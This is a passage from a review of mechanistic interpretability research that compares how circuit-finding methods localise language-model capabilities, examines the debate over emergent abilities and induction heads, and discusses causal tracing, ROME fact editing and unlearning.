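Most of the overlap between component circuits comes from whole MLP blocks. Under EAP-IG, the addition circuit consisted of 24 of the 26 MLP blocks and no heads in Gemma 2 2B, and all 28 MLP blocks and about as many heads in Llama 3.2 3B. Removing so many blocks would presumably ruin any task, so a gap near zero reveals little about how the model adds. Gemma's necessity scores are also weaker evidence because the matched random control has only two blocks left to draw from.

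Li and Subramani suggest that the blocks do general work that every task depends on, such as storing knowledge. But as with the MLP backbone that Hanna and colleagues found, the tasks may rely on different neurons inside the same blocks. The specificity of the neuron circuits supports this second explanation.

Some components seem to be general-purpose. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three heads) belonged to all six task circuits. One head, in layer 15, apparently retrieves whatever information is relevant to the current task, since it directed 34 per cent of its attention to the digits during addition and 47 per cent to the names in the indirect-object task.

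The researchers also removed only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. For most tasks, this damaged the other tasks at least as much as the targeted one. Addition was the exception, losing 95 per cent of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25 per cent. This fits the evidence for specialised arithmetic heads and suggests that arithmetic may be unusually easy to localise.

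### Why few neurons recur

Low reuse can occur because the model solves each example differently, or because a stable mechanism uses different units for different inputs. For example, one of the lookup-table features in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Only 2 in 100 random sums meet this condition, so such a unit would not appear in half of the examples' circuits even if the model used the same table for every sum. A head that fetches digits would appear in all of them. Components may therefore be reused more than neurons partly because they perform operations common to many questions, while neurons represent content specific to each question.

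A preliminary experiment with features from sparse autoencoders is consistent with this. In Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits had an average reuse of 17.3 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent for neuron circuits and at least 91 per cent on every task for component circuits. The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and roughly a tenth of the size. Removing the 256 features common to most indirect-object examples left the model's accuracy at 100 per cent, while removing each example's own top features made the right name more than 100,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features represent the sentence template and that the features that pick the name differ between examples. However, the individual sets were at least four times as large as the common set, which could account for some of the difference.

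Researchers could test whether the mechanism is stable by grouping units by function. For addition, they could put all the units that respond to a pair of final digits into one class and check whether that class is important in every example. Without this grouping, they can't tell from a low reuse score whether the model uses a large lookup table or a collection of unrelated tricks.

### Two methods, two circuits

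EAP-IG and RelP produced considerably different component circuits for the same task, with an average overlap of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. If the circuits were of equal size, the two methods would share about 37 per cent of their components, and the two tasks under EAP-IG about 72 per cent.

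The disagreement between the two methods is less serious than it seems, partly because EAP-IG gives MLP blocks high scores on every task, which raises the overlap between its circuits. Two random tenths of a model's components would overlap by only about 0.05, so the methods do agree to some extent. They also lead to the same general contrast between components and neurons. But a particular list of heads found with one method is weak evidence that another method would return the same list.

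Circuits disagree more when more choices of method vary. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, a preprint on GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices that published work leaves open, including the scoring method, the kind of ablation and the measure of success. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections. Mahale also turned each circuit into a plain statement of the kind that European regulators might require. Of these statements, 48 per cent placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44 per cent mainly in late layers.

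Circuit size explains part of this. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a circuit of 10 entirely inside a circuit of 1,000 has an overlap of only 0.01 with it. With size held fixed, two circuits disagreed about the layers in 27 per cent of pairs, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. Just over half of the circuits also qualified on comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's performance drops when the circuit is removed. A small set of connections can meet this criterion without being able to do the task alone. Mahale's result is strong evidence against treating one analysis as final, but weaker evidence that the behaviour has no stable location.

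### Different circuits for the same computation

Two circuits with different connections might still perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word. After a sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C", the model should continue with "D". The words came from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and a fifth condition used a natural mixture. Searching for a circuit three times per condition in each model gave 75 circuits.

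Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model the figures were 0.385 and 0.366. Someone who looked only at the connections might conclude that the model has separate machinery for rare and common words. To check, the researchers took the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one band. They then compared the gain on that band with the gain on the others:

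transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the band's own words

If the common connections give 60 per cent accuracy everywhere, adding the "rare-word" connections might raise it to 80 per cent on rare words and 79 per cent elsewhere. The gain elsewhere would then be 19/20 of the gain on rare words, a transfer efficiency of 95 per cent. The measured values were between 81 and 97 per cent. The supposedly specialised connections therefore helped almost as much with other words as with those in their own band, and only 1 to 2 per cent of them appeared in all three searches of that band.

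These tests can detect specialisation. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for each rule. The same procedure then found circuits that differed in both structure and function. This makes the negative result for word frequency much more convincing, although the method could still miss specialisation within a component or at particular token positions.

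Many studies test a circuit while keeping all the outgoing connections of its components, including connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues also show that this lenient test can inflate a circuit's apparent accuracy, by as much as 85 percentage points in their experiments.

### Tests of published circuits

An earlier study asked whether well-known circuits meet the standards that the word implies. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set three strict tests:

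- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other about equally often.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's score on an example should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one that the researchers had added at random.

Two circuits that researchers hand-wrote into a model passed all three tests. Of four circuits discovered in trained transformers, the one that continues repeated sequences passed two, the one that completes code documentation passed one, and the indirect-object circuit and the year-comparison circuit passed none.

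The failure of the indirect-object circuit is unsurprising, since Wang and colleagues had already found gaps in it. The strict tests assume that a circuit meets the ideal until the data contradict it, so a circuit can pass more easily when the set of examples is small. Shi and colleagues stress that the discovered circuits are far from random. Their results count against the idea that a published circuit contains exactly the parts responsible for a behaviour, but are consistent with the weaker claim that it contains many of the important ones.

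### Is there only one circuit to find?

Better methods might not remove the disagreement, because a network can contain several equally good circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation *identifiable*, a term borrowed from statistics, if it is the only candidate that meets the criteria. They trained tiny networks on logic functions such as XOR so that they could check every candidate.

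XOR shows how the problem arises. It can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same answer through different intermediate steps. In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons, the researchers found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, the neurons in each subnetwork could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. The researchers also started from two possible algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

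These counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Adding a harmless neuron to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit, so many of the 85 may be near copies. Networks also had fewer valid explanations when they were trained on more logic functions at once, up to about four. Language models use their neurons for far more tasks, which might reduce the number further. But part of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

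There is some evidence that separate sets of neurons can have the same effect in language models too. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and gave them the activations they had on the first step alone. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, Simba in this example. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Among questions where changing all 12 neurons worked, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference on 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident in its answer. The samples are small, and the subsets for each question all came from the same 12 preselected neurons.

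Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control a network. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. Locating an ability is more demanding, since it means claiming that the ability is in one place and not in another.

Claims that a head is necessary avoid much of this difficulty. If two separate circuits can each do a task, neither is necessary, and there is no single circuit for the task. But if the model can't do the task with one head disabled, every sufficient circuit must contain that head, provided that adding units to a working circuit never breaks it. Researchers can therefore agree that a head is necessary while disagreeing about the rest of the circuit. For this reason, the claim that arithmetic depends on a few heads is more secure than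 any complete diagram of how a model adds.

### The localisation studies compared

Whether a unit appears necessary still depends on what replaces its output. In another experiment by Yavuz, setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent. Replacing their outputs with those from other capital-city questions had almost no effect, because their activity was nearly the same on every question. The neurons supply something the model uses for all these questions, but apparently nothing about a particular country. Han and colleagues' main ablation would also miss such neurons.

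The main localisation studies differ on this point and on several others:

| Study | Units | Rule for choosing them | How many | How the study disables units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Subramani, components | Heads and MLP blocks | High score in at least half of the examples | From the top 10% per example | Zeros, then averages | Gap of 0.7 or 5.4 points between own and other circuits |
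| Li and Subramani, neurons | MLP neurons | The same | The same | The same | Gap of 29.4 or 26.8 points |
| Han and colleagues | MLP neurons at the last token | Largest total effect over pairs of similar prompts | Top 0.1% | Values from the paired prompt | Drop of 25.9 points within a domain, 2.5 across domains |
| Bair and colleagues | Attention heads | Regression on random ablations, without universal heads | Up to 5 | Switching heads off | Drop of 41 or 60 points on word problems in two models, at most 4 on general language |
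| Hanna and colleagues | Connections between components | Smallest set that keeps 85% of performance | Varies by task | Disabling everything outside the set | Overlap of 0.15 for grammar, 0.11 for functional tasks, 0.11 between the two |
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Attention heads | Highest synergy relative to redundancy | Top quarter | Noise in the weights | Large loss in mathematics, no other domain tested |

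The clearest conflict, between findings of unspecific components and findings of specialised neurons or heads, mostly disappears when their methods are compared. Han and colleagues looked inside the MLP blocks, where Li and Subramani also find specificity. Bair and colleagues left out the MLP blocks and set aside the heads that every task needs. Suppose two tasks share 90 units and each also uses 10 of its own. Their full circuits would have an overlap of 90/110, or 0.82, while a search for only the distinctive units would give an overlap of zero, and both would describe the network correctly.

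Han and colleagues added up each neuron's effects over a whole task, so a neuron could qualify by mattering greatly in a few examples. The low reuse of neurons makes this a serious possibility, but nobody has checked it for their 46 tasks. Shared machinery can explain why circuits for different kinds of task overlap, but it doesn't explain why two grammar circuits in the study by Hanna and colleagues had so little in common. Those circuits consist of connections, and two tasks may use the same neurons through different connections, but no study has compared overlap in neurons with overlap in connections on the same tasks.

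### Specialised neurons and synergistic heads

In the middle layers, Han and colleagues find many neurons that serve one kind of task, while Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues find heads that carry information jointly and suggest that these heads support general abilities. The two findings concern different units and different quantities, so both can be true. Heads could combine the pieces of a problem, which would make them synergistic, and specialised neurons in the next MLP block could respond to particular combinations. The head in layer 15 of Llama 3.2 3B that attends to digits or names depending on the task could be one of the heads that combine information, although nobody has measured its synergy.

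If this division of labour holds, damaging the synergistic heads should harm language, arithmetic, physical and social reasoning alike, while damaging the specialised neurons should harm one domain at a time. If different synergistic heads serve different domains, the core would itself be modular. The existing noise test used only mathematics, so its results are consistent with either possibility.

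### An experiment to decide between the views

A decisive experiment would keep the model, the tasks and the ablations the same and change only the rule for choosing units. The tasks would cover several domains, each in two formats, such as multiple choice and free answers, to distinguish the effects of the kind of thinking from those of the question format. Researchers would choose the units using half of the tasks and test them on the other half.

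The researchers would choose sets of heads by attribution, by regression on random ablations, by synergy and at random, with the number of heads in each layer matched across sets. They would repeat this for neurons without the synergy rule, since comparing every pair of neurons would take too much computation. They would ablate each set in two ways. The first would use activations from other questions of the same task, which removes only what distinguishes the questions. The second would use activations from a different domain, which also removes what the task's questions have in common. To test sufficiency, they would apply the second ablation to everything outside the set.

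The views predict different results:

- On the circuit view, a small set should perform a task by itself, and sets from different attribution methods should be interchangeable even if their members differ.
- On the modular view, a set chosen on arithmetic in one format should be needed for new arithmetic tasks in the other format, but much less for grammar.
- On the integration view, synergistic heads should matter more than other heads from the same layers, and removing two of them together should often do little more harm than removing either one.
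- On the top-down view, removing a few directions from the residual stream should affect a domain more selectively than removing the same amount of activity from individual heads or neurons.

More than one prediction could succeed, for example if general heads pass their output to specialised neurons. If no set did better than random sets from the same layers on the new tasks, localisation in heads and neurons would have failed for that model. This failure would be meaningful only if the procedure can detect localisation where it exists, so the researchers would first run the whole procedure on a network with a known division of labour, like the small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained to follow two rules.

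## Does the sudden appearance of a capability show that it belongs to the whole?

People who think a capability belongs to the whole network often argue from its sudden appearance. A model fails at a task through much of its training and then succeeds, or a larger model succeeds where every smaller one researchers tried had failed. They compare this to water freezing, a collective change that no single molecule can undergo. On this analogy, the capability would be a collective property that no part of the network explains.

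In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík discusses networks that suddenly become able to solve some type of mathematical problem. He infers from similar cases in other sciences that the contributions of many neurons have become established in the behaviour of the whole network. He considers phase transitions a good sign of emergence, but he doesn't think that suddenness defines it.

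Some sceptics make the opposite inference, that without a sudden jump there is no reason to attribute a capability to the whole. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the apparent jumps come from the way researchers score models. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, a research institute, that there was no evidence that the whole is "greater than the sum of its parts". Both inferences assume that how quickly a capability appears shows how it is distributed in the network.

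### Jumps produced by the scoring

The debate began with Wei and colleagues, who collected dozens of cases in which models scored near chance up to a certain size and well above chance beyond it. On one test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was to blame, but Google's PaLM later rose above chance at 540 billion parameters without a major change to either.

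Schaeffer and colleagues replied that steady improvement can look like a jump if the score gives no credit for partly correct answers. Suppose that an answer has n tokens and that the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The share of completely correct answers is then

exact match = pⁿ

For answers of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Correct tokens out of 10, on average | Exact match |
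|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 6.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |

Per-token accuracy rises by the same amount with each row, but exact match hardly changes at first and then rises from 0.11 to 0.60.

GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition fit this account. The models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters got 1, 8 and 80 per cent of the answers right. If every answer had three digits and errors were independent, they would have got about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of the individual digits right. Per-digit accuracy would then have risen by about 19 points per doubling of model size between the two smaller models and about 13 points per doubling between the two larger ones, with no late jump.

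Wei and colleagues had warned of this effect. On six tasks, they found that the probability small models gave to the right answers was already rising while their scores stayed near chance. They doubted that this explained everything, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is a single label. But accuracy on a single label has a threshold too. With two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the score from zero to full marks.

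### Jumps that remain under smooth measures

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation with measures that have no threshold. At points during training, they gave models two sets of multiple-choice exam questions and recorded the probability of the right option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. With four options, a model that guesses blindly scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, while one that gives the right option 0.7 and the others 0.1 each scores 0.12. Both measures improved only after the model's loss on its training text fell below a certain value. Du and colleagues therefore propose defining emergence by this loss instead of model size.

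Whether a model acquires a capability also depends partly on chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, compared models that differed in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting values. The results fell into two clusters, one of successes and one of failures. On addition, the clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer. Larger models were more likely to succeed.

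Random variation between training runs could produce a jump at a particular size even if nothing special happens there. Suppose that every successful run scores 90 per cent and every failed run scores 0, and that the chance of success rises gradually from 10 per cent in small models to 80 per cent in large ones. The average over many runs would climb smoothly from 9 to 72 per cent, but a developer who trains only one model of each size would see the score jump from 0 to 90 per cent.

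The calculation by Schaeffer and colleagues therefore holds for long answers marked right or wrong, but it doesn't account for every jump. Wei and colleagues had acknowledged that the model size at which a capability appears depends on the quality of the training data, and it now seems to depend on chance as well. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) infers a genuine reorganisation of the network from simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. These measures can show that something changed abruptly, but not how much of the network changed. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* treats emergence as a hypothesis to break down and test, and distinguishes effects of the metric from the formation of a new mechanism.

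### A standard that does not require suddenness

Krakauer and colleagues argue that suddenness is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Their criterion is whether a few macro variables can replace the detailed description, as in fluid dynamics, which describes water even when nothing changes suddenly. A computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds the last control loop, but they don't count the resulting jump in performance as emergence.

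They also doubt the comparison with freezing. Temperature is a single quantity, whereas the "scale" of a language model refers to billions of parameters, each of which training adjusts separately, or to a large body of text with its own structure. A network can take its organisation from that text, much as a program gets its organisation from a programmer. In the extreme case, the network would copy every regularity in the text one by one and form no simpler internal description.

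No claim about language models fully meets the standard set by Krakauer and colleagues, but they name some candidates. In one study, a model's test loss fell sharply as it acquired an internal representation of syntax, which seemed to allow a simpler description of what the model was doing. Another candidate is OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. Nobody scaled this model up, so the case for it does not rest on a sudden change. Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the model uses this representation to choose moves, and they cite a later study that found a large "bag of heuristics" instead of a compact representation of the board. They are more confident about a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition. As it grew, the statistics of its weights changed form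 at the point where its test error peaked and began to fall again.

Meeting the standard would not show that a capability is spread across the network. In the list-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues found, a single attention head estimates nesting depth, a coarse quantity that stands in for many details.

### How two heads can produce a jump

Induction heads, which also take part in the indirect-object circuit, are the standard example of a sudden change with a local cause. Olsson and colleagues described them in 2022 as a basis for in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use patterns from earlier in the prompt. Suppose that a text contains the word "attention" as two tokens, "atten" and "tion", and later breaks off after "atten". The model can complete it in two steps:

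1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head works at the position of "tion" and records there that the preceding token was "atten".
2. At the second "atten", the induction head attends to the position with that record and copies its token, "tion", into the prediction.

Neither head helps with this task on its own, because the induction head needs the earlier head's record to find a match, and that record is useless until a later head reads it. Olsson and colleagues found that in-context learning improved sharply during a short phase of training, when these heads formed.

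A simple model shows why such a dependence can produce a jump. Let the two heads have strengths a and b between 0 and 1, and let performance be a × b. While performance is still low, training improves each head at a rate proportional to the strength of the other, because a better record is worth more if something can read it. If both start at 0.01, they grow exponentially:

| Time | Strength of each head | Performance |
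|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

Ninety-nine per cent of the improvement comes in the second half of the period. With three parts that all depend on each other, each part would take 91 per cent of the time to grow from 0.01 to 0.1, at which point performance would still be only 0.001. A sharp jump therefore requires parts that depend on each other, but two or three are enough.

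A single local mechanism might even cause jumps on many tests. Sheng Lu and colleagues argued in 2024 that the abilities people call emergent result from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. Havlík objects in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the prompt is an integral part of the network's activity, so the behaviour still belongs to the whole. But if this argument held, every capability would belong to the whole, including one that fails when researchers disable a few attention heads.

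### Attention patterns found by chance

The best recent evidence on local causes is in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, by Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026). They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. For each run, they looked for the first saved snapshot at which the model's most likely next token was correct. The tasks included copying a sequence, continuing a numbered list and identifying the indirect object in a sentence.

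Some small models never learned to copy, while all twenty models with 160 or 410 million parameters did. Larger models learned earlier on average, but the timing varied between seeds. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one snapshot and the next, so the jump was not an artefact of the metric.

To find the cause, the researchers took the first successful snapshot and the one before it. They gave heads in the earlier model the attention weights of the later one, which determine the positions each head reads from, and left the earlier model's parameters unchanged. They tested the heads one at a time and selected the 16 with the largest effect. Transferring the attention weights of all 16 together made the capability appear in the earlier model, and transferring fewer gave a smaller increase. In the copying task, one head had learned to attend to the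 previous token and another to the token that the model had to copy, and the task needed both.

This is strong evidence that attention patterns were the bottleneck, but weaker evidence that 16 heads are the whole cause. An attention pattern depends on the output of earlier layers, so copying it also brings in the effects of other changes in those layers. The researchers also selected the heads using the test prompt. In the largest model, the sets of heads selected for different copying prompts had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance, so the mechanism is only partly shared between prompts.

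A cleaner test used an artificial puzzle in which a one-layer transformer received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each the parity of three particular input bits. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped in steps. In the step that Baherwani and colleagues examined, the model learned one output bit, and two heads switched from attending almost evenly to all the inputs to attending to the relevant ones. When the researchers biased attention towards the right inputs from the start, the model learned smoothly and almost at once. The delay had therefore come almost entirely from finding the three inputs rather than from combining them, even though parity is information that the bits carry only jointly, a kind of synergy that some researchers treat as a criterion of emergence.

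The difficulty of the search also depended on the number of inputs. There are 560 ways to choose three inputs out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose eight, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. Patterns that used about half of the inputs were the hardest to learn, and with 32 inputs the model almost never succeeded within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one input or on all of them. In another puzzle, lengthening the sequence without changing the rule turned an easy task into one that no model learned in that time. This kind of threshold reflects how long the search takes, and crossing it doesn't require the whole network to reorganise.

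Baherwani and colleagues suggest that larger models succeed more often because each head is a separate chance to find the pattern. If each head had a 2 per cent chance of finding it in a given period, a model with 16 heads would succeed 28 per cent of the time, and one with 144 heads 95 per cent of the time. More heads helped in both puzzles, but more layers did not always help. Transformers with 8 or 12 layers failed at the parity puzzle, which one layer could solve. It is unclear how far these findings extend to complex capabilities, since the language models were small and the tasks simple.

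### A concentrated circuit that grows gradually

Local mechanisms can form gradually. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, studied how models handle semantic roles, the parts that people and things play in an event. "The courier delivered the package to the" calls for a destination, such as "office", while "The courier delivered the package with the" calls for an instrument, such as "truck". The researchers built circuits for eight roles using the integrated-gradients version of attribution patching and tracked them through the training of Pythia models.

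In the largest of these models, which has one billion parameters, at the end of training the top 20 heads and MLP blocks held 89 to 92 per cent of the attribution in the four circuits that the study reports in most detail. (Its abstract gives a looser limit of 28.) This concentration is less extreme than it sounds, because the researchers had already cut each circuit to its 200 strongest connections, which left 31 to 36 heads and blocks. The percentages probably refer to these reduced circuits, in which 20 heads and blocks would hold 56 to 65 per cent even if the attribution were spread evenly.

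The circuits' size and connection density changed smoothly over training, and Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that the circuits formed by gradual refinement. Their search for a sudden change in concentration adds little support. For the beneficiary role, for example, it placed the change anywhere between steps 128 and 10,000, a range too wide to locate a sudden change or rule one out. For the instrument role, the best estimate (step 50,000) lies outside its own confidence interval.

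The circuits took shape gradually, but the beneficiary circuit's ability to do the task without the rest of the model rose sharply at about step 50,000, dropped and then partly recovered. A circuit's contribution to behaviour can therefore change abruptly even while its structure develops gradually.

### The effect of attention design

How many heads a capability depends on may also reflect design choices unrelated to the way it arose. In standard attention, each head computes a query at the current position, compares it with a key at every position it can read, and copies values from the positions that match best. In grouped-query attention, several heads share the same keys and values, which saves memory. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia models, which use standard attention, with Qwen2.5 models, which use the grouped kind. He disabled heads one after another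 until performance had fallen by 80 per cent:

| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Recall of facts known to all models in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | No working circuit | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(For factual recall in the smallest Qwen model, the text also gives a figure of eight.)

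The counts differ much more between the two families than between sizes within a family, so a large model doesn't have to spread a capability over more heads than a small one. But the two families' counts are not directly comparable, because disabling one set of shared values in these Qwen models affects six or seven query heads. If each of the six removals for induction in the 7B model disabled one such set, they would affect 42 query heads, more than the 28 that Venkatesh removed from the largest Pythia model. The families also differ in training data and methods, so isolating the effect of attention design would require comparing models that are otherwise identical.

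Damage to a component can also disrupt a capability that isn't located there. In the two larger Qwen models, performance on both the indirect-object task and factual recall collapsed after damage to the first-layer heads, while removing heads from other layers had little effect. This doesn't show that the first-layer heads are specific to either task. They may do something that nearly every task requires, like the universal heads that Bair and colleagues found.

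Venkatesh describes a phase transition in factual recall between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Removing all the attention heads in the first layer reduced accuracy by 36 per cent in the smallest Qwen model and by 97 and 93 per cent in the larger two. Three model sizes are too few to tell a sudden change from a gradual one. If there was a sudden change, it was in where the models were vulnerable, since even the smallest could already recall most of the facts in the shared set.

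### Suddenness and distribution

All four combinations of speed and spread seem to occur:

| | Few components | Many components |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Each output bit in the parity puzzle | Induction in Pythia |
| Gradual | Semantic-role circuits | The synergistic core in Pythia-1B |

Baherwani and colleagues saw induction appear abruptly in Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, but the finding that it is spread over 22 to 28 heads comes from Venkatesh's separate study of larger ones. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues saw the synergistic core form gradually, but it is an organisation of the middle layers rather than a capability. Even so, the parity puzzle alone refutes the inference that a capability must belong to the whole if it appears suddenly, and the semantic-role circuits show that gradual formation doesn't imply a diffuse mechanism.

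How suddenly a capability appears and how widely it is spread across the network are therefore logically independent, but they could be correlated. If mechanisms with more interdependent parts appear more abruptly, as the simple model of two or three parts suggests, a jump is some evidence that several parts have to work together. To measure the correlation, researchers would have to follow many capabilities through the same training runs, score them with continuous measures and count the components each needs.

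A reorganisation of the whole network, comparable to freezing, should affect many capabilities at once, but they seem to arrive separately. Li and colleagues, whom Havlík cites in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, found that a large language model began to generalise at different times in different domains during training. In the study by Baherwani and colleagues, even different prompts for the same copying task began to work at different training steps.

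## Does knowing where a capability sits allow one to explain or change it?

Researchers use the location of a capability to explain how the network computes its answers, to predict the effects of damage, and to choose which weights to edit. A location can be useful for one of these purposes but not the others. For example, knowing where the five arithmetic heads in Llama-3.1-8B are lets researchers predict that damaging them would ruin the model's arithmetic, but it doesn't explain how the model adds. Retraining those heads also may not be the best way to improve its arithmetic.

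Researchers have studied the link between location and editing longest for single facts, which are much narrower than capabilities but easier to change and check.

### Tracing and rewriting a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. They then added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" a less likely answer. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one activation to its original value:

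indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

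They tested this by rewriting facts with a method called ROME (rank-one model editing). It treats the output matrix W of one MLP block as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key k is the block's internal activity at the end of "Space Needle", and the new value v is a vector that makes the model say "Paris". ROME changes W so that k returns v. For any other key q, the output then changes by

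(v − Wk) × [(C⁻¹k) · q] / [(C⁻¹k) · k]

The matrix C records which keys are common in ordinary text, and its inverse limits how much the edit changes their outputs. If q equals k, the fraction is 1 and the output becomes exactly v. If the fraction is 0.1 for the key of another landmark, that landmark's output moves by a tenth as much. On a standard test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the intended answer 99.8 per cent of the time, up from 22.2 per cent before editing.

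The researchers could change facts at the place they had traced them to, which looked like a success for localisation, but they hadn't shown that the traced layer was a better place to edit than others. They conjectured that any middle MLP block could store any fact equally well.

### Editing in the "wrong" layer

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, completed correctly. For each one they measured the tracing effect at several layers, then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of those layers and scored the result:

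rewrite score = (P(false answer) after − P(false answer) before) / (1 − P(false answer) before)

Facts with a large tracing effect at a layer were generally not easier to rewrite there, although they should have been if tracing identified the best place to edit. Rewrite scores measure how far an edit raises the probability of the new answer, and an edit that raises it from 0.10 to 0.91 scores 0.9. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

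ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance behind the 94.7 per cent figure probably comes from the contrast between the last layer and the rest. That left little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. In those tests the layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

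Tracing helped most when the editing task copied the tracing experiment, with noise added to the subject and the true answer as the target. Even then it added only about 3 points, so the mismatch between the two tasks explains little of the failure.

Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Information about a subject builds up over many layers, and a strong enough edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing therefore measures where a model carries information while it answers, which isn't necessarily the best place to change the answer. They still credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

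Researchers still use tracing to narrow the search. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced tracing on Gemma 2 2B and edited layers 3 to 10. It also tested the choice of layers directly by making the same 1,000 edits in each of eight candidate bands and comparing the results.

### Removing knowledge

Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge from a model without retraining it from scratch. Location might matter more here than in rewriting, because a model can stop giving an answer while the information remains in its weights. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes editing the MLP blocks that look up a fact instead of the later parts that extract the answer. Editing only the later parts could leave the fact in the residual stream, where an attacker might find another way to extract it.

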